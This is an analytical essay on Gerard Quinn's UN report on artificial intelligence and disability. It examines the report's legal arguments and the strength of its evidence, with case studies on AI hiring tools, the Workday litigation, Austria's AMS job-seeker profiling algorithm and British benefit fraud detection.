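# Gerard Quinn's 2022 UN report on artificial intelligence and disability

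## What is the report, and what authority does it have?

Gerard Quinn's *Rights of persons with disabilities* (2021) is a 20-page report to the Human Rights Council, a United Nations (UN) body of 47 member states. Quinn, an Irish lawyer, wrote it as Special Rapporteur on the rights of persons with disabilities, an unpaid independent expert whom the Council appoints to study and report on one subject. A page or two covers his activities during 2021. The rest is about artificial intelligence (AI), by which Quinn mostly means software that learns patterns from past data and applies them to new people, such as job applicants or benefit claimants.

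Quinn argues that this software could greatly help disabled people at work, in education and at home, but that it also discriminates against them in ways that are very hard to detect. He traces the harm to four causes: data that represent disabled people badly or leave them out, systems that outsiders cannot inspect, a tendency to skip the individual adjustments that disabled people are entitled to, and a lack of effective remedies. Secrecy makes the other three worse, because people who don't know that a program marked them down for a disability can hardly complain about it. When presenting the report, Quinn gave the example of applicants whom a system rules out because of a facial disfigurement. Their chance of challenging the decision was "practically zero", according to the summary in UN Geneva's *Human Rights Council Discusses Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

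Quinn's stated aim, a fairly modest one, was to start a debate about what AI meant for the world's roughly one billion disabled people. Other UN experts had already written about AI and human rights, but he found little detailed work on disability.

### What a Special Rapporteur can do

Experts in these posts are not UN staff, receive no pay from the UN and serve for at most six years, according to the GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress. They serve in a personal capacity, as Northeastern University School of Law's *Special procedures* explains, so Quinn did not speak for Ireland. Quinn's successor, Heba Hagrass (2024), notes in a report also titled *Rights of persons with disabilities* that the disability post dates from 2014.

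Quinn worked under resolution 44/10, which the Council adopted without a vote on 16 July 2020. The draft, the UN Human Rights Council's *Special Rapporteur on the rights of persons with disabilities* (2020), lists what the expert may do: gather information about violations, consult governments and disabled people's organizations, give technical advice, make recommendations, and report every year to the Council and the General Assembly. Nothing on the list allows the expert to order a government to act or to penalize a company. Country visits depend on the host, because the Council only asks states to give "serious consideration" to such requests. States likewise need only "consider" the expert's recommendations. Quinn made no country visits in 2020 or 2021 because of the pandemic.

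The post gives its holder an audience, and Quinn brought considerable standing to it. He wrote a 2002 UN study that helped start the drafting of the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, and during the drafting he led the delegation of Rehabilitation International, a disability organization, according to Just Security's *Gerard Quinn*. He had also drafted disability policy at the European Commission and founded a centre for disability law in Ireland. When the Council appointed him in October 2020, he held a chair in international disability law at Leeds, according to the University of Leeds' *School of Law Professor appointed to prestigious United Nations role*. The 2022 report reflects this legal background. Its legal argument is largely Quinn's own, and it relies on other people's work for its account of how the software behaves.

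The report is dated 28 December 2021, but Quinn wrote it for the Council session that opened two months later. He presented it on 14 March 2022, the date on Australia's statement in the debate (DFAT's *Interactive Dialogue with the Special Rapporteur* (2022)). Most people therefore call it the 2022 report, though some, such as the campaign group Privacy International in its *Submission to the OHCHR on the rights of persons with disabilities*, call it the 2021 report. Both names refer to the document with the UN symbol A/HRC/49/52.

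### How Quinn prepared it

Quinn sent a questionnaire to governments, national human rights institutions, UN agencies, civil society groups, businesses, and disabled people and their organizations. He received 35 contributions. The *Call for inputs* from the UN human rights office (OHCHR) set a deadline of 3 November 2021, suggested a limit of 2,500 words and accepted replies only in English. The finished report came less than eight weeks after that deadline.

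In that time Quinn combined the replies with academic papers, journalism and earlier UN reports. He did not test software or run a survey, and he does not estimate how many people AI systems have wrongly turned down. Each factual claim in the study is therefore about as strong as its source.

Two of the contributions give a fair idea of what Quinn had to work with. One came from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit in Washington and Brussels, with three American disability rights groups as co-signers. The Center's *Comments to UN SR for Disability Report on Artificial Intelligence* (2021) covers health care, policing, hiring, schools and credit, with particular attention to US law. Its most concrete material concerns automated decision-making (decisions about a person that software makes with little or no human judgement) in public benefits. American claimants had sued over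 software that cut their support, and had successfully argued that poorly designed, opaque systems violated their constitutional right to notice, an explanation and an appeal. On hiring, the Center relied on its own 2020 report about recruitment tools. Quinn cites that report too, so his text and the submission should not count as independent sources on hiring.

The other contribution, from the European Disability Forum (2021), reprints the questionnaire. Quinn asked about benefits as well as dangers, about complaints and court cases, and about whether anyone had consulted disabled people. He also said he expected to propose "red lines" against harmful uses. The published report contains no list of banned uses. The closest Quinn came was asking states to consider a moratorium on the riskiest systems.

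The Forum mainly supplied information on European law, especially the rules that require public bodies to buy accessible products, along with examples of helpful technology from its earlier publications. It said little about complaints, referring Quinn to Equinet, the network of European equality bodies, and mentioning only one official ruling, a Swedish privacy fine over facial recognition in schools. On consultation, it said that it had commented on the European Union's draft AI law and considered that the drafters had "largely ignored" its comments. Both submissions help identify where harm might occur, but neither measures how often it does.

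### What binds states, and what does not

Quinn's report is not binding, but the Convention, a 2006 treaty, binds the states that have joined it. By late 2025, 193 states and one regional organization had joined, according to the United Nations (2025), and 108 states had ratified its Optional Protocol, which lets individuals bring complaints. A Committee of 18 independent experts monitors how states carry out the Convention and publishes general comments interpreting it, which are influential but not binding. States that have joined must comply with any duty Quinn restates from the Convention, but they are free to reject his arguments for extending a duty to cover something new.

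His argument rests first on equality, the subject of article 5. Article 2 defines discrimination as any distinction or exclusion on the basis of disability with the "purpose or effect" of impairing a person's equal enjoyment of rights. Because the definition includes effects, nobody has to prove that a programmer meant to shut disabled people out. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, in *General comment No. 6 (2018) on equality and non-discrimination*, gives the example of a candidate with restricted mobility whose job interview is upstairs in a building with no elevator. The employer has invited everyone on the same terms but has still put that candidate at a disadvantage. An online test that does not work with a blind applicant's screen reader puts that applicant at a similar disadvantage. The Committee adds that states must tackle discrimination immediately and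 may not phase in the duty.

Article 2 also makes it discrimination to refuse reasonable accommodation unless it would impose a disproportionate burden. An accommodation is an adjustment that one disabled person needs in order to take part equally, such as modified equipment or a different work schedule. The Committee considers it reasonable if it works for the person concerned, and considers cost only afterwards, when deciding whether the burden is disproportionate. An employer who argues that an accommodation costs too much must prove it, and the cost is weighed against the assets of the whole organization, not the budget of one department.

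All these duties fall on states, but companies build most AI systems and do much of the hiring. Article 4.1(e) requires states to act to eliminate discrimination by "any person, organization or private enterprise", and the Committee agrees that the equality guarantee extends to the private sector. A software company is still not answerable under the treaty itself. A rejected applicant needs a national law to rely on, and the state must provide one that works. Quinn finds further support in article 9.2(h), on promoting accessible technology at an early stage of design, but he says only that it "hints at" a robust duty to regulate and encourage the private sector.

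The rest of article 9 is about accessibility, which covers whether disabled people can use buildings, services and technology. Quinn deliberately places this second to his main concern, how AI tools treat people. A deaf applicant might have no trouble using a captioned video interview and still lose marks because the software scores vocal enthusiasm.

The last main support is article 4.3, which requires states to consult representative organizations, meaning those led by disabled people, and to involve them actively in decisions that concern disabled people. Quinn writes that these organizations also have a right to take part in deliberations among businesses. The treaty supports this less clearly, since article 4.3 applies to governments. He also goes beyond the text of article 30.3, which requires states to prevent intellectual property law from becoming an unreasonable barrier to cultural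 materials. He proposes applying the same principle to the secrecy around AI systems, and openly presents this as a suggestion.

### Can accommodation be owed before anyone asks?

In paragraph 42, Quinn writes that the duty of reasonable accommodation "may have an anticipatory dimension". If an employer can reasonably foresee that an interview tool will affect disabled applicants, it should consider what adjustments to offer before one applies. His second example is biometric identification, such as fingerprint or face scans, when people need it to access schooling, health care or the vote.

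The Committee divides the duties differently in *General comment No. 6*. It treats accessibility as a duty that states and organizations owe in advance to disabled people in general. Accommodation is an "individualized reactive duty" that starts when a particular person needs access or asks for an adjustment, and the two sides must work out its content together. Quinn cites the general comment for the point that accommodation is individual, but he cites no authority for the anticipatory dimension.

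The Committee also says that an employer can owe accommodation without a request if it should have realized that the person had a disability that might require it, which softens the contrast a little. But this applies only to an actual person whose situation the employer could have noticed. A company that buys screening software for next year's applicants does not yet know who they will be, so Quinn goes further than the Committee, and his use of "may" suggests that he knew this.

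There is good reason to take that step, because the Committee's model assumes that a disabled person and an employer can talk. If a program rejects the application first, that conversation may never happen. Applicants who do not know what the program measures also cannot know what adjustment to request, so a duty that depends on a request would protect very few of them.

An employer cannot tailor an adjustment to someone who has not yet appeared, but it can prepare ways around the tool: advance notice of what the test measures, a contact who can change the test, or assessment by a person. Quinn proposes a parallel hiring track without algorithms for some share of all candidates. Because these arrangements are open to anyone who needs them, they look rather like accessibility measures. Much of his biometric example also seems to concern accessibility, since one of the failures he describes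 is neglect of accessibility standards.

Whether a duty is called accessibility or accommodation matters in practice because the two allow different defences. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities' *General Comment No. 2* describes accessibility as unconditional, so an organization may not excuse its failure to provide it by pointing to the burden. An employer who owes only accommodation may do so if it can prove the burden is disproportionate. Quinn's reading could therefore leave disabled applicants with a weaker claim than accessibility would give them. His reading helps most when general accessibility standards don't meet a person's needs. The Committee accepts that this will happen, and gives the example of a person who does not read Braille and so needs accommodation instead.

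Employers and regulators may not need paragraph 42 to reach Quinn's practical conclusion. The Committee already treats a neutral-looking test that disproportionately screens out disabled people as indirect discrimination, whether or not anyone has asked for an adjustment. If a state enforced that rule, employers would have a strong reason to check a tool before using it. This seems a firmer basis for the advance duty than the one Quinn chose.

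## How can AI discriminate against disabled people, above all in hiring?

Quinn blames much of the discrimination in hiring software on the past data that developers use to build it. But several of his examples have more to do with the test that applicants take, and better data would do little to fix those problems.

### Learning from past hires

Developers of hiring models usually start with records of employees the company considers successful. The software finds the features these employees share and scores new applicants by how closely they match this profile, which Quinn calls a "standard" good employee.

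If the company has hired few disabled people, careers shaped by disability will be rare among its successful hires, and the model will tend to give such careers low scores. This can happen even if the records never mention disability. Quinn gives the example of a résumé without internships. In its submission to him, the Center for Democracy & Technology gave the example of a gap left by medical leave, which the applicant gets no chance to explain.

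Employee performance records can also reflect exclusion that happened after hiring. Binns and Kirkham (2021), in *How Could Equality and Data Protection Law Shape AI Fairness*, point out that the workplace itself may have held some people back. An employee who never received suitable equipment may have done poorly, and the model will then rate similar applicants as poor prospects. Because the records only show how people worked in the conditions they had, they cannot show how well a disabled applicant would work with an adjustment, which Quinn says developers almost never consider.

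Quinn slightly overstates the problem when he writes that relying on previous employees "necessarily" creates a biased data set, since he makes an exception for companies that already hired inclusively. He doubts, though, that such companies can be relied on to exist.

### Proxies and time limits

A proxy is a measurable feature that software uses in place of the quality its developers want to judge. Quinn's main example comes from lending. In some lenders' models, correct use of capital letters in a loan application predicts a higher chance of repayment. That may be true of borrowers in general but wrong for someone with dyslexia, whose use of capital letters is unrelated to her finances.

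Some hiring tools also use proxies, scoring applicants on games or personality tests that are supposed to reveal attention span, impulsivity or extroversion. The Center for Democracy & Technology objects that these traits may have little to do with the essential parts of a job, so the tests can rule out people with cognitive or mental health disabilities who could do the work.

Speed is perhaps the simplest proxy, and Quinn warns that timed online tests may disadvantage people who use assistive technology. In an invented example, a test has 60 questions, a limit of 60 minutes and a pass mark of 45. Two applicants each correctly answer 90% of the questions they reach. One takes a minute per question. The other uses a screen reader, software that reads the page aloud, and takes 90 seconds. The first applicant passes with 54 correct answers, while the second reaches only 40 questions and fails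 with 36.

| Applicant | Time allowed | Questions reached | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a screen reader | 60 minutes | 60 | 54 |
| With a screen reader | 60 minutes | 40 | 36 |
| With a screen reader | 90 minutes | 60 | 54 |

Under the standard time limit, the second applicant could not have passed even if she had correctly answered all 40 questions she reached, because passing required 45 correct answers. At her usual accuracy, she needs 75 minutes to pass and 90 to match the other applicant. Deleting disability from the employer's data would not have helped her, because the software never used that information and only counted correct answers within a time limit.

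The employer might reply that the job requires speed. If staff must handle 60 items an hour, speed is relevant, but it should be measured with the equipment she would have on the job. If they don't have to work that fast, the limit is hard to defend. According to the Center for Democracy & Technology, American law prohibits hiring criteria that tend to screen out disabled candidates without serving a business need, or that ignore how candidates would perform with accommodations.

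### Video interviews and chatbots

Some interview software scores facial expressions, eye contact and vocal enthusiasm. Quinn writes that developers typically build video screening tools without disabled test subjects, so they may not discover that a tool misreads an unusual face until someone has already missed out on a job because of it. Binns and Kirkham observe that extra time does not necessarily help. A longer interview will not make a person whose disability limits her facial movements resemble past successful candidates, so she needs a different kind of assessment.

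An interview chatbot that does not work with a screen reader excludes a blind applicant before she is scored, because she cannot complete the interview.

A human reviewer only partly protects disabled applicants from being rejected before anyone has considered an adjustment, since Quinn notes that people often accept the software's output uncritically. British law treats employers much as the Committee does, requiring adjustments only for individuals whose disability they know about or should know about. But Binns and Kirkham explain that service providers in Britain must plan for disabled people they have not met, so the anticipatory duty Quinn wants already exists in British law, though not for hiring.

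Disabled people can face similar problems once they are hired. Monitoring software often checks for specific behaviours, and the Center for Democracy & Technology warns that it may penalize workers who complete their tasks in an unusual way. Quinn cites a 2020 report by the Trades Union Congress, the British union federation, for "emerging evidence" that such systems flag disabled workers more often than their colleagues.

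### How strong is Quinn's evidence?

Quinn's claims about facial analysis need the most correction. He writes that "evidence shows" it may not work well for people with conditions such as Down's syndrome, achondroplasia (a form of dwarfism) or a cleft lip. His source, *Toward Fairness in AI for People with Disabilities* (Guo, Kamar and colleagues, 2019), is a position paper written mainly at Microsoft Research. It introduces the same conditions with the words "We hypothesize". Guo and colleagues did not measure how facial analysis performed on people with these conditions. They asked other researchers to find out whether the problems exist in practice, and acknowledged that the answer might be no.

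The prediction is sensible, because someone whose face moves less after a stroke will look different on camera from most of the people in an emotion detector's training data. But Quinn's paragraph gives no error rate, so an employer cannot tell whether to expect the software to fail for one such applicant in fifty or for half of them. Guo and colleagues do cite measurements for other technology, such as higher error rates when software identifies objects in photographs taken by blind people. Quinn also mentions "documentary evidence" that some algorithms judged disabled people untrustworthy because of their faces, but he gives no specific source.

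Quinn's account of the industry was also slightly out of date. HireVue, which sells video interview software, had said that facial actions could make up 29% of a candidate's score. Binns and Kirkham report that the company dropped this kind of analysis after an outside audit. Quinn cites their article on credit scoring but doesn't mention this.

Quinn is more careful with the example about capital letters. Binns and Kirkham take the link between capitalization and creditworthiness from a 2020 paper by Berg and colleagues, and add that people with dyslexia "might" lose out. Quinn keeps the "might" but widens the group to disabled people in general. Neither he nor Binns and Kirkham report any comparison of dyslexic borrowers' scores with other people's. The example is a good illustration of how a proxy can go wrong, but weak evidence that using capitalization to judge creditworthiness has hurt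 anyone.

### What later studies have measured

Quinn wrote before the release of ChatGPT, and much of the newer research concerns large language models, the software behind such chatbots. Some of this research measures discrimination directly.

Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025), in *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias*, had language models choose between candidates of the same gender and race, with identical qualifications, experience and backgrounds, who had answered a question about disability differently. The study used jobs, such as cashier and software developer, in which disabled and non-disabled people have similar employment rates. The models consistently favoured candidates who said they had no disability, and were also less likely to choose candidates who had declined to answer.

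Everything else was equal, so the answer must have made the difference. Withholding it from the software would help here, unlike in the timed test. Many employers collect such answers only to monitor diversity and do not need to include them in a screening prompt. The experiment therefore shows a bias in the models, but how many applicants it affects depends on what information employers give the models.

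*ABLEIST* (2025) tested six language models on 2,820 hiring scenarios that varied the candidate's disability, gender, nationality and caste, with particular attention to India. It measured eight kinds of harm, including tokenism and treating disabled people as inspirational or superhuman. Harm increased significantly when the candidate was disabled, and rose further for disabled candidates whose gender or caste also put them at a disadvantage. Many existing tools for detecting harmful text missed these harms.

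These measures mostly capture how a model portrays a candidate, not whether she gets the job. A manager who reads that an applicant is "inspiring" might hire her or doubt her competence. Kamruzzaman and Kim's result bears more directly on Quinn's argument because their models made selections. Neither study examined facial analysis or timed tests, so neither fills the gap that Guo and colleagues left.

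### Why is discrimination so hard to prove?

Quinn writes that outsiders cannot see how these systems work because companies protect their code as intellectual property and some models are too complex for anyone to follow. He adds that organizations may delete personal data, or never gather it, because of data protection concerns, which can make it almost impossible to establish later whether discrimination took place.

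In the United Kingdom, Binns and Kirkham note, people who claim indirect discrimination have to show that a practice puts their group at a disadvantage, but they need not explain why. An applicant with good evidence of who passed and who failed could in principle win without showing how the software works. The leading American case shows how difficult that evidence can be to get.

In February 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software helps employers screen applicants. He had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday and received only rejections. According to HR Dive, many arrived immediately or in the middle of the night, so he inferred that they were automatic. He alleges discrimination based on race, age and disability. His main legal theory is disparate impact, the American counterpart of indirect discrimination.

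The court let the case proceed in July 2024. In May 2025 it allowed Mobley to bring other applicants into a collective action, but only on the age claims, as Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) explains. News stories about a huge class of rejected job seekers therefore concern age discrimination.

In March 2026, Judge Rita Lin dismissed a disability claim by another plaintiff, Jill Hughes, but let her amend it. Hughes, who has asthma and has survived cancer, then alleged that hiring software can infer poor health from medical leave or from patterns that suggest treatment and recovery. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) gives gaps in employment history as an example of these "proxy indicators". Lin allowed the claim to go ahead on 22 June.

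This is Quinn's proxy argument in a lawsuit, but the ruling was narrow. Lin rejected Workday's argument that Hughes lacked permission to add the new theory, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. She did not decide whether Workday's software uses health proxies, and no ruling so far has decided whether it discriminates against disabled people. Workday calls the claims false and says that its customers control their own hiring, that its technology considers only job qualifications, and that it rigorously tests its products for harm to protected groups.

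The plaintiffs have not been able to examine those tests. On 29 May 2026 the court ruled that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's bias-testing data, because its lawyers had curated it. The court also ruled that Workday need not hand over data about applicants, because its contracts make that data the property of the employers who buy the software, as CDF Labor Law (2026) reports. An earlier discovery order, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025), concerned the group-membership data that Workday had used to check certain models for bias. Workday replied that "no such data exists". It may still have run tests, but it is unclear how anyone could compare results for disabled and non-disabled applicants without such data.

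Quinn blamed secrecy largely on intellectual property and complexity. In this case the obstacles are legal privilege and the division of data between a vendor and its customers, and publishing the code would not remove either.

Quinn found only a handful of formal complaints in 2021, and litigation remains rare, although surveys cited by Claims Journal found that more than 80% of US employers use AI in hiring. Experts told Claims Journal that many applicants don't know that software assessed them, and that cases about new technology are complex. American applicants can also expect less help from the federal government. In April 2025 President Trump directed two enforcement agencies to stop using the disparate-impact theory, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*.

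### Would more representative data help?

Quinn asks companies to make their data sets "much more realistic and representative of the diversity of disability". But elsewhere he warns against quick fixes for bias and describes disability as too fluid and varied to record as a simple yes or no. He still considers a fully representative data set "challenging, but not impossible", though he offers no example of one.

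More data can help with only some of these faults. If face-tracking software cannot find someone's eyes, training it on more pictures of similar faces may well solve the problem. But if the employer rewards eye contact, the improved software will only record more accurately that an autistic applicant looked away. More data would not give the applicant in the timed test another 30 minutes. And a company that has never hired disabled people has no records of their success to add to the data.

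The variety of disabilities also makes fairness difficult. In *AI Fairness for People with Disabilities*, Trewin (2018) argues that this variety, along with the many ways people adapt to their disabilities, is part of why fairness for disabled people differs from fairness by age, gender or race. Guo and colleagues add that software may treat disabled people as outliers even when the data include them.

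Small numbers of disabled applicants also make it hard to check a hiring tool for bias. If a condition affects one person in a thousand, a data set of 10,000 applicants would contain about ten people who have it. If the tool wrongly rejected three of them, the true error rate for that group could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. An auditor could pool many conditions to get a more precise estimate, but the average might hide that the tool works for wheelchair users and fails nearly everyone who stammers.

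Any such audit also requires someone to record who is disabled. Binns and Kirkham explain that removing this information usually doesn't prevent discrimination, because other features in the data correlate with disability. Developers can instead collect it while building the model and adjust the model until its results meet a chosen standard of fairness. Then only the people in the training and test data have to disclose whether they are disabled. Another method also feeds each applicant's disability status into the finished system, so that it can weigh the same feature differently for different people. This can be more accurate, but it requires every applicant to disclose their status.

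British law is unusually open to the second method for disability, because treating a disabled person more favourably does not count as direct discrimination against everyone else. Data protection law is stricter. Binns and Kirkham wrote in 2021 that it allowed fully automated decisions to rely on disability data only with explicit consent or for a substantial public interest. Consent means little if people cannot freely refuse it, and someone who badly needs a job may feel unable to.

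Applicants have good reason to hesitate, since even declining to answer reduced a candidate's chances in Kamruzzaman and Kim's experiment. Quinn does not fully resolve this conflict. He wants disabled people to be able to control and delete their data, yet complains that deletion can hide discrimination. A sensible compromise would be to test a tool on paid volunteers and keep their data away from anyone making hiring decisions. That would allow some measurement without asking each applicant to take the risk, though it would not show how the tool treats an employer's actual applicants.

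The volunteers would also need categories that make sense to them. *Cripping AI* (2026) rejects a rigid division between disabled and non-disabled people, and calls for research into how AI practices construct some people as disabled. An auditor who compares rejection rates still needs some groups, but for many purposes, asking whether someone uses a screen reader or needs extra time would be more useful than asking for a diagnosis.

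Companies can find some faults without statistics. A blind tester could discover within minutes that a chatbot does not work with her screen reader, and could time herself on an online test. For these problems, Quinn's advice to hire disabled developers and consult organizations that represent disabled people from the start seems more useful than his call for better data. Companies could also follow that advice without building a database of anyone's disabilities.

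## What does AI change in benefits, public services and accessibility?

A wrong decision about a state benefit can do more damage than a wrong hiring decision, because a rejected job applicant can try another employer, while someone who depends on a benefit usually has only one place to apply. Quinn nevertheless gives benefits only two short paragraphs. In paragraph 30 he writes that AI systems have sometimes become "gatekeepers" for social protection, and that biased data can restrict who receives help such as unemployment assistance. This particularly worries him because so many disabled people live in poverty. In paragraph 49 he adds that governments may use AI to decide who gets help with disability-related costs without making clear how they reach those decisions. Article 28 of the Convention covers the right at stake, which is to an adequate standard of living and social protection.

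Neither paragraph cites a source, although Quinn writes in the first that "research has revealed" the problem. The American litigation over benefits software in the Center for Democracy & Technology's submission was some of the best evidence available to him. His most concrete example from a public service is in a paragraph about hiring, where he writes that an employment agency's tool gave disabled people a negative weighting and that the agency gave them less support as a result. He identifies the agency as Austrian only in a footnote.

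### How the Austrian algorithm worked

Austria's public employment service (AMS) helps unemployed people find work and funds their training. In 2016 it began developing a system to predict each person's chances of finding a job, and it started testing the system in late 2018. A contractor built the statistical models from past employment records. According to Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), the models used each person's age group, gender, nationality group, education, health impairment, care duties, occupation, career history, regional job market and time with the service.

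*Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* reconstructs the method from official documents. Each answer raised or lowered a person's total by a fixed amount, and a formula converted the total into a probability. The system made a short-term and a long-term prediction, which together determined the person's group.

| Group | Predicted chance of unsubsidized work | Planned support |
|---|---|---|
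| A (high) | Above 66% for at least three months' work in the next seven months | Less, because these people would probably find work anyway |
| B (middle) | Everyone else | Most of the money for training and other programmes |
| C (low) | Below 25% for at least six months' work in the next two years | Less, with supervision by an outside institution |

The AMS justified this by saying that expensive programmes did little to improve the chances of people in groups A and C.

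Quinn's source for the effect of disability is *Austria's employment agency rolls out discriminatory algorithm, sees no problem* (Kayser-Bril, 2019), an article by a journalist at the campaign group AlgorithmWatch. It reported that one published model gave negative weights to disabled people, women and people over 30. The AMS had released only two of its 96 models.

Suppose, for illustration, that a health impairment subtracts 0.5 from the total. Without the impairment, a woman with a total of −0.85 would have a 30% chance in the long-term prediction and be in group B. The impairment would lower her total to −1.35 and her chance to 21%, so she would move to group C and lose support. But if the same impairment lowered a stronger candidate's short-term chance from 70% to 59%, that person would move from group A to group B and get more support. Quinn's account leaves out this possibility. People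 lost support because of a negative weight only if it pushed them below the lower threshold, which was most likely for those who already had other disadvantages, such as a patchy work record.

The models recorded health impairment as a single yes or no. A person with a back injury would therefore lose the same number of points in a given model whether she was looking for desk work or warehouse work. The inputs also included nothing about what she could do with an adjustment.

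The AMS replied that its predictions reflected the "harsh reality" of the labour market. That may well be true, and it is a reasonable defence of the predictions, but it is a weaker defence of how the AMS planned to use them. Knowing that employers tend to turn disabled people away could equally be a reason to give them more help. Austria's Ombudsman Board argued that if the low predictions kept coming true, the service's support had not improved these people's prospects. *Algorithmic Profiling* warns of a feedback loop in which people who get less help find fewer jobs, and the next version of the model is trained on those results.

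The predictions were also sometimes wrong. The contractor reported that between 81% and 91% of its group C predictions were correct, so roughly one or two in ten people placed in that group did find lasting work. It published figures for nine sets of job seekers, including women, men and people in particular provinces, but not for disabled people.

People in Group C would still have had access to 90–95% of support measures, but not to expensive specialized training, according to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*. Yet someone who can no longer do her old job because of an impairment may need exactly that training.

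### How the court case ended

Austria's data protection authority banned the AMS system in August 2020, with effect from 1 January 2021, the day advisers were due to be required to use it. The authority found that no law clearly allowed this kind of profiling, and it feared that advisers would sometimes rely on the score alone. The Federal Administrative Court overturned the ban in December 2020. When Quinn wrote, the AMS had suspended the system and was waiting for a decision from the Supreme Administrative Court.

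The Verwaltungsgerichtshof set that judgment aside on 21 December 2023. Two weeks earlier, in a case about German credit scores, the Court of Justice of the European Union had ruled that calculating a score can itself count as an automated decision if what happens next depends heavily on the score. It was therefore not enough that an AMS adviser formally made the final decision. The lower court had to reconsider the case because it had not established how much the score influenced advisers or what else they considered.

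On 1 September 2025 the lower court ruled for the AMS a second time. According to PPC Land, it found that advisers had to interview each person first and could correct the score, and that the software could not then overwrite the correction. The AMS also had ways to spot advisers who routinely accepted the result. By the time of the ruling, the AMS had been required to delete all the system's data and the project was over, according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025), an entry in an EU agency's database, nevertheless describes the ruling as supporting "continued use" of the tool.

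The ruling goes against Quinn's warning that people tend to accept a program's output uncritically, but the court relied largely on the service's instructions, training and controls. Compulsory use never began, so nobody found out whether busy advisers would have kept questioning the scores.

The case was also about data protection throughout, and none of these rulings decided whether subtracting points for a health impairment was disability discrimination. Two legal scholars told Kayser-Bril that the system was probably unlawful, but the directive one of them cited covers sex discrimination. The AMS said it complied with all anti-discrimination rules. The negative weight and the link between scores and support are well documented, but Quinn's claim that disabled people received less support as a result goes beyond his source, which described a system due to start the following year.

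### Fraud detection in Britain

A later British case has drawn the Committee's attention, though there is less evidence about disabled claimants. The Department for Work and Pensions, which runs most British benefits, uses algorithms to look for fraud. In January 2024 it told Parliament that these systems "do have biases in", and that the question was whether the law prohibited those biases, "because you have to bias to catch fraudsters". Privacy International's *UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities* presents this as a shocking admission that the bias is intentional.

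The department had a point, since a fraud model is useful only if it rates some claims as riskier than others. The model becomes a problem if it flags honest disabled claimants more often than other honest claimants. This could easily happen, for example because a person whose condition changes from week to week may give answers that look inconsistent. But Privacy International gives no figures on how often the models flag disabled people, so its account does not establish that they flag them more often.

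In a follow-up report on the United Kingdom, the Committee expressed concern that AI tools "may harbour inherent biases" that could lead to punitive measures, and it criticized a bill that would have allowed more automated decisions in social security. Privacy International had raised the same concerns in a submission to the Committee, so the Committee's comments are not independent confirmation of them. The Committee's gravest criticism, about deaths among disabled people after they had gone through benefit assessments, concerned the assessment process as a whole rather than AI specifically.

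### Tools that disabled people use themselves

Quinn is much more hopeful about assistive technology. He describes navigation tools for blind people and software that finds step-free routes through a city. Eye-tracking lets someone who cannot use her hands control a computer by looking at the screen, and speech recognition produces captions for deaf people. Adaptive learning programs adjust lessons to each student.

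Quinn does not say how well any of these tools work. His references include a project description, a reply from the government of Chile and an innovation strategy. These are reasonable sources on what people are building, but poor evidence that it helps. His account of facial analysis has the same weakness.

More recent UN work has not filled the gap. The United Nations' *Leaving no one behind* (2025), a background note for a conference on the Convention, describes some AI tools as "life-changing", but acknowledges a shortage of statistics and evidence-based studies. It says that users' experiences range "from positive overall to very disappointing". Its examples include a system that tells blind people who is nearby and where they are looking, and a wheelchair steered by the user's facial expressions. Both come from research published between 2018 and 2020, and the note reports no results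 from everyday use.

An average accuracy figure would not be enough to judge these tools. Speech recognition may do well overall and still fail a person with a speech impairment, and a wheelchair controlled by facial expressions would be of little use to someone who cannot easily move her face. Users also differ in how easily they can catch mistakes. A deaf person may notice that a caption makes no sense, but a blind person who asks what is in a photograph usually cannot check the answer. A useful trial would therefore test each tool with the people it is for and record which errors they missed.

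Some of these tools can also leave disabled people more isolated, depending on how institutions use them. Quinn welcomes personalized learning but points out that article 24 of the Convention requires inclusive education. On his reading, a school that gives a disabled pupil her own program and then teaches her separately has used the technology to justify segregation. He also mentions "growing evidence" that AI helps decide who gets educational opportunities, but his footnote only links to a Chilean school admissions website, with no information about how the system treats disabled children.

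Quinn calls robots and other AI tools "a boon" for people who want to live independently, but later warns that service providers could use them to replace human carers, with serious risks to mental health. His source for the warning is a 2017 European Parliament resolution on robotics, so it is more a political concern than a research finding. The two passages are compatible. A device that lets someone get out of bed without waiting for a carer gives her more control over her day, but if the local authority then cancels the carer's visits to save money, she may lose contact with the only person she regularly sees.

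### Why does Quinn put discrimination before accessibility?

In paragraph 38, Quinn puts accessibility second to what a tool does to a disabled person when someone else uses it. The Austrian system helps explain why. Making the software work with a job seeker's screen reader, or giving her full access to every AMS website, would not have changed her score or kept her out of group C, because the adviser operated the software.

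A person who cannot use a website knows it at once and can complain, but someone with a low score may not know that the score exists.

Quinn returned to the distinction in *Statement by Mr. Gerard Quinn*, a speech he gave on 13 June 2023 for a meeting of the countries that have joined the Convention. He said AI was "not the traditional digital inclusion agenda", meaning the effort to make existing technology, such as the internet, available to more people. He argued that disabled people had lost out when the internet spread in the 1990s and had been trying to catch up ever since through piecemeal laws on web accessibility. He wanted them to take part in decisions about AI while it was still developing.

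The distinction is useful, but many public services involve both problems. For example, when a biometric scanner does not work for a disabled claimant, she is denied the benefit because the scanner is inaccessible. Online services are often hard to use even in rich countries. In a 2021 European Disability Forum survey cited in a UN note, 45% of disabled people in the European Union reported difficulty using digital public services. Quinn was right that accessibility had already received more attention, but that does not mean governments had achieved it. According to the same note, only about 20% of countries regulate the accessibility of mobile communications, broadcasting, the internet and public information technology.

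### Is AI a distant concern for poorer countries?

When Quinn presented his study on 14 March 2022, one speaker, unnamed in UN Geneva's summary of the debate, objected that the subject was far removed from the lives of millions of people who had no food or water, let alone digital technology. The speaker called AI "still very fancy for many developing countries" and thought it better to focus on matters that affected disabled people's daily lives. Other speakers said that 80% of disabled people lived in low-income countries.

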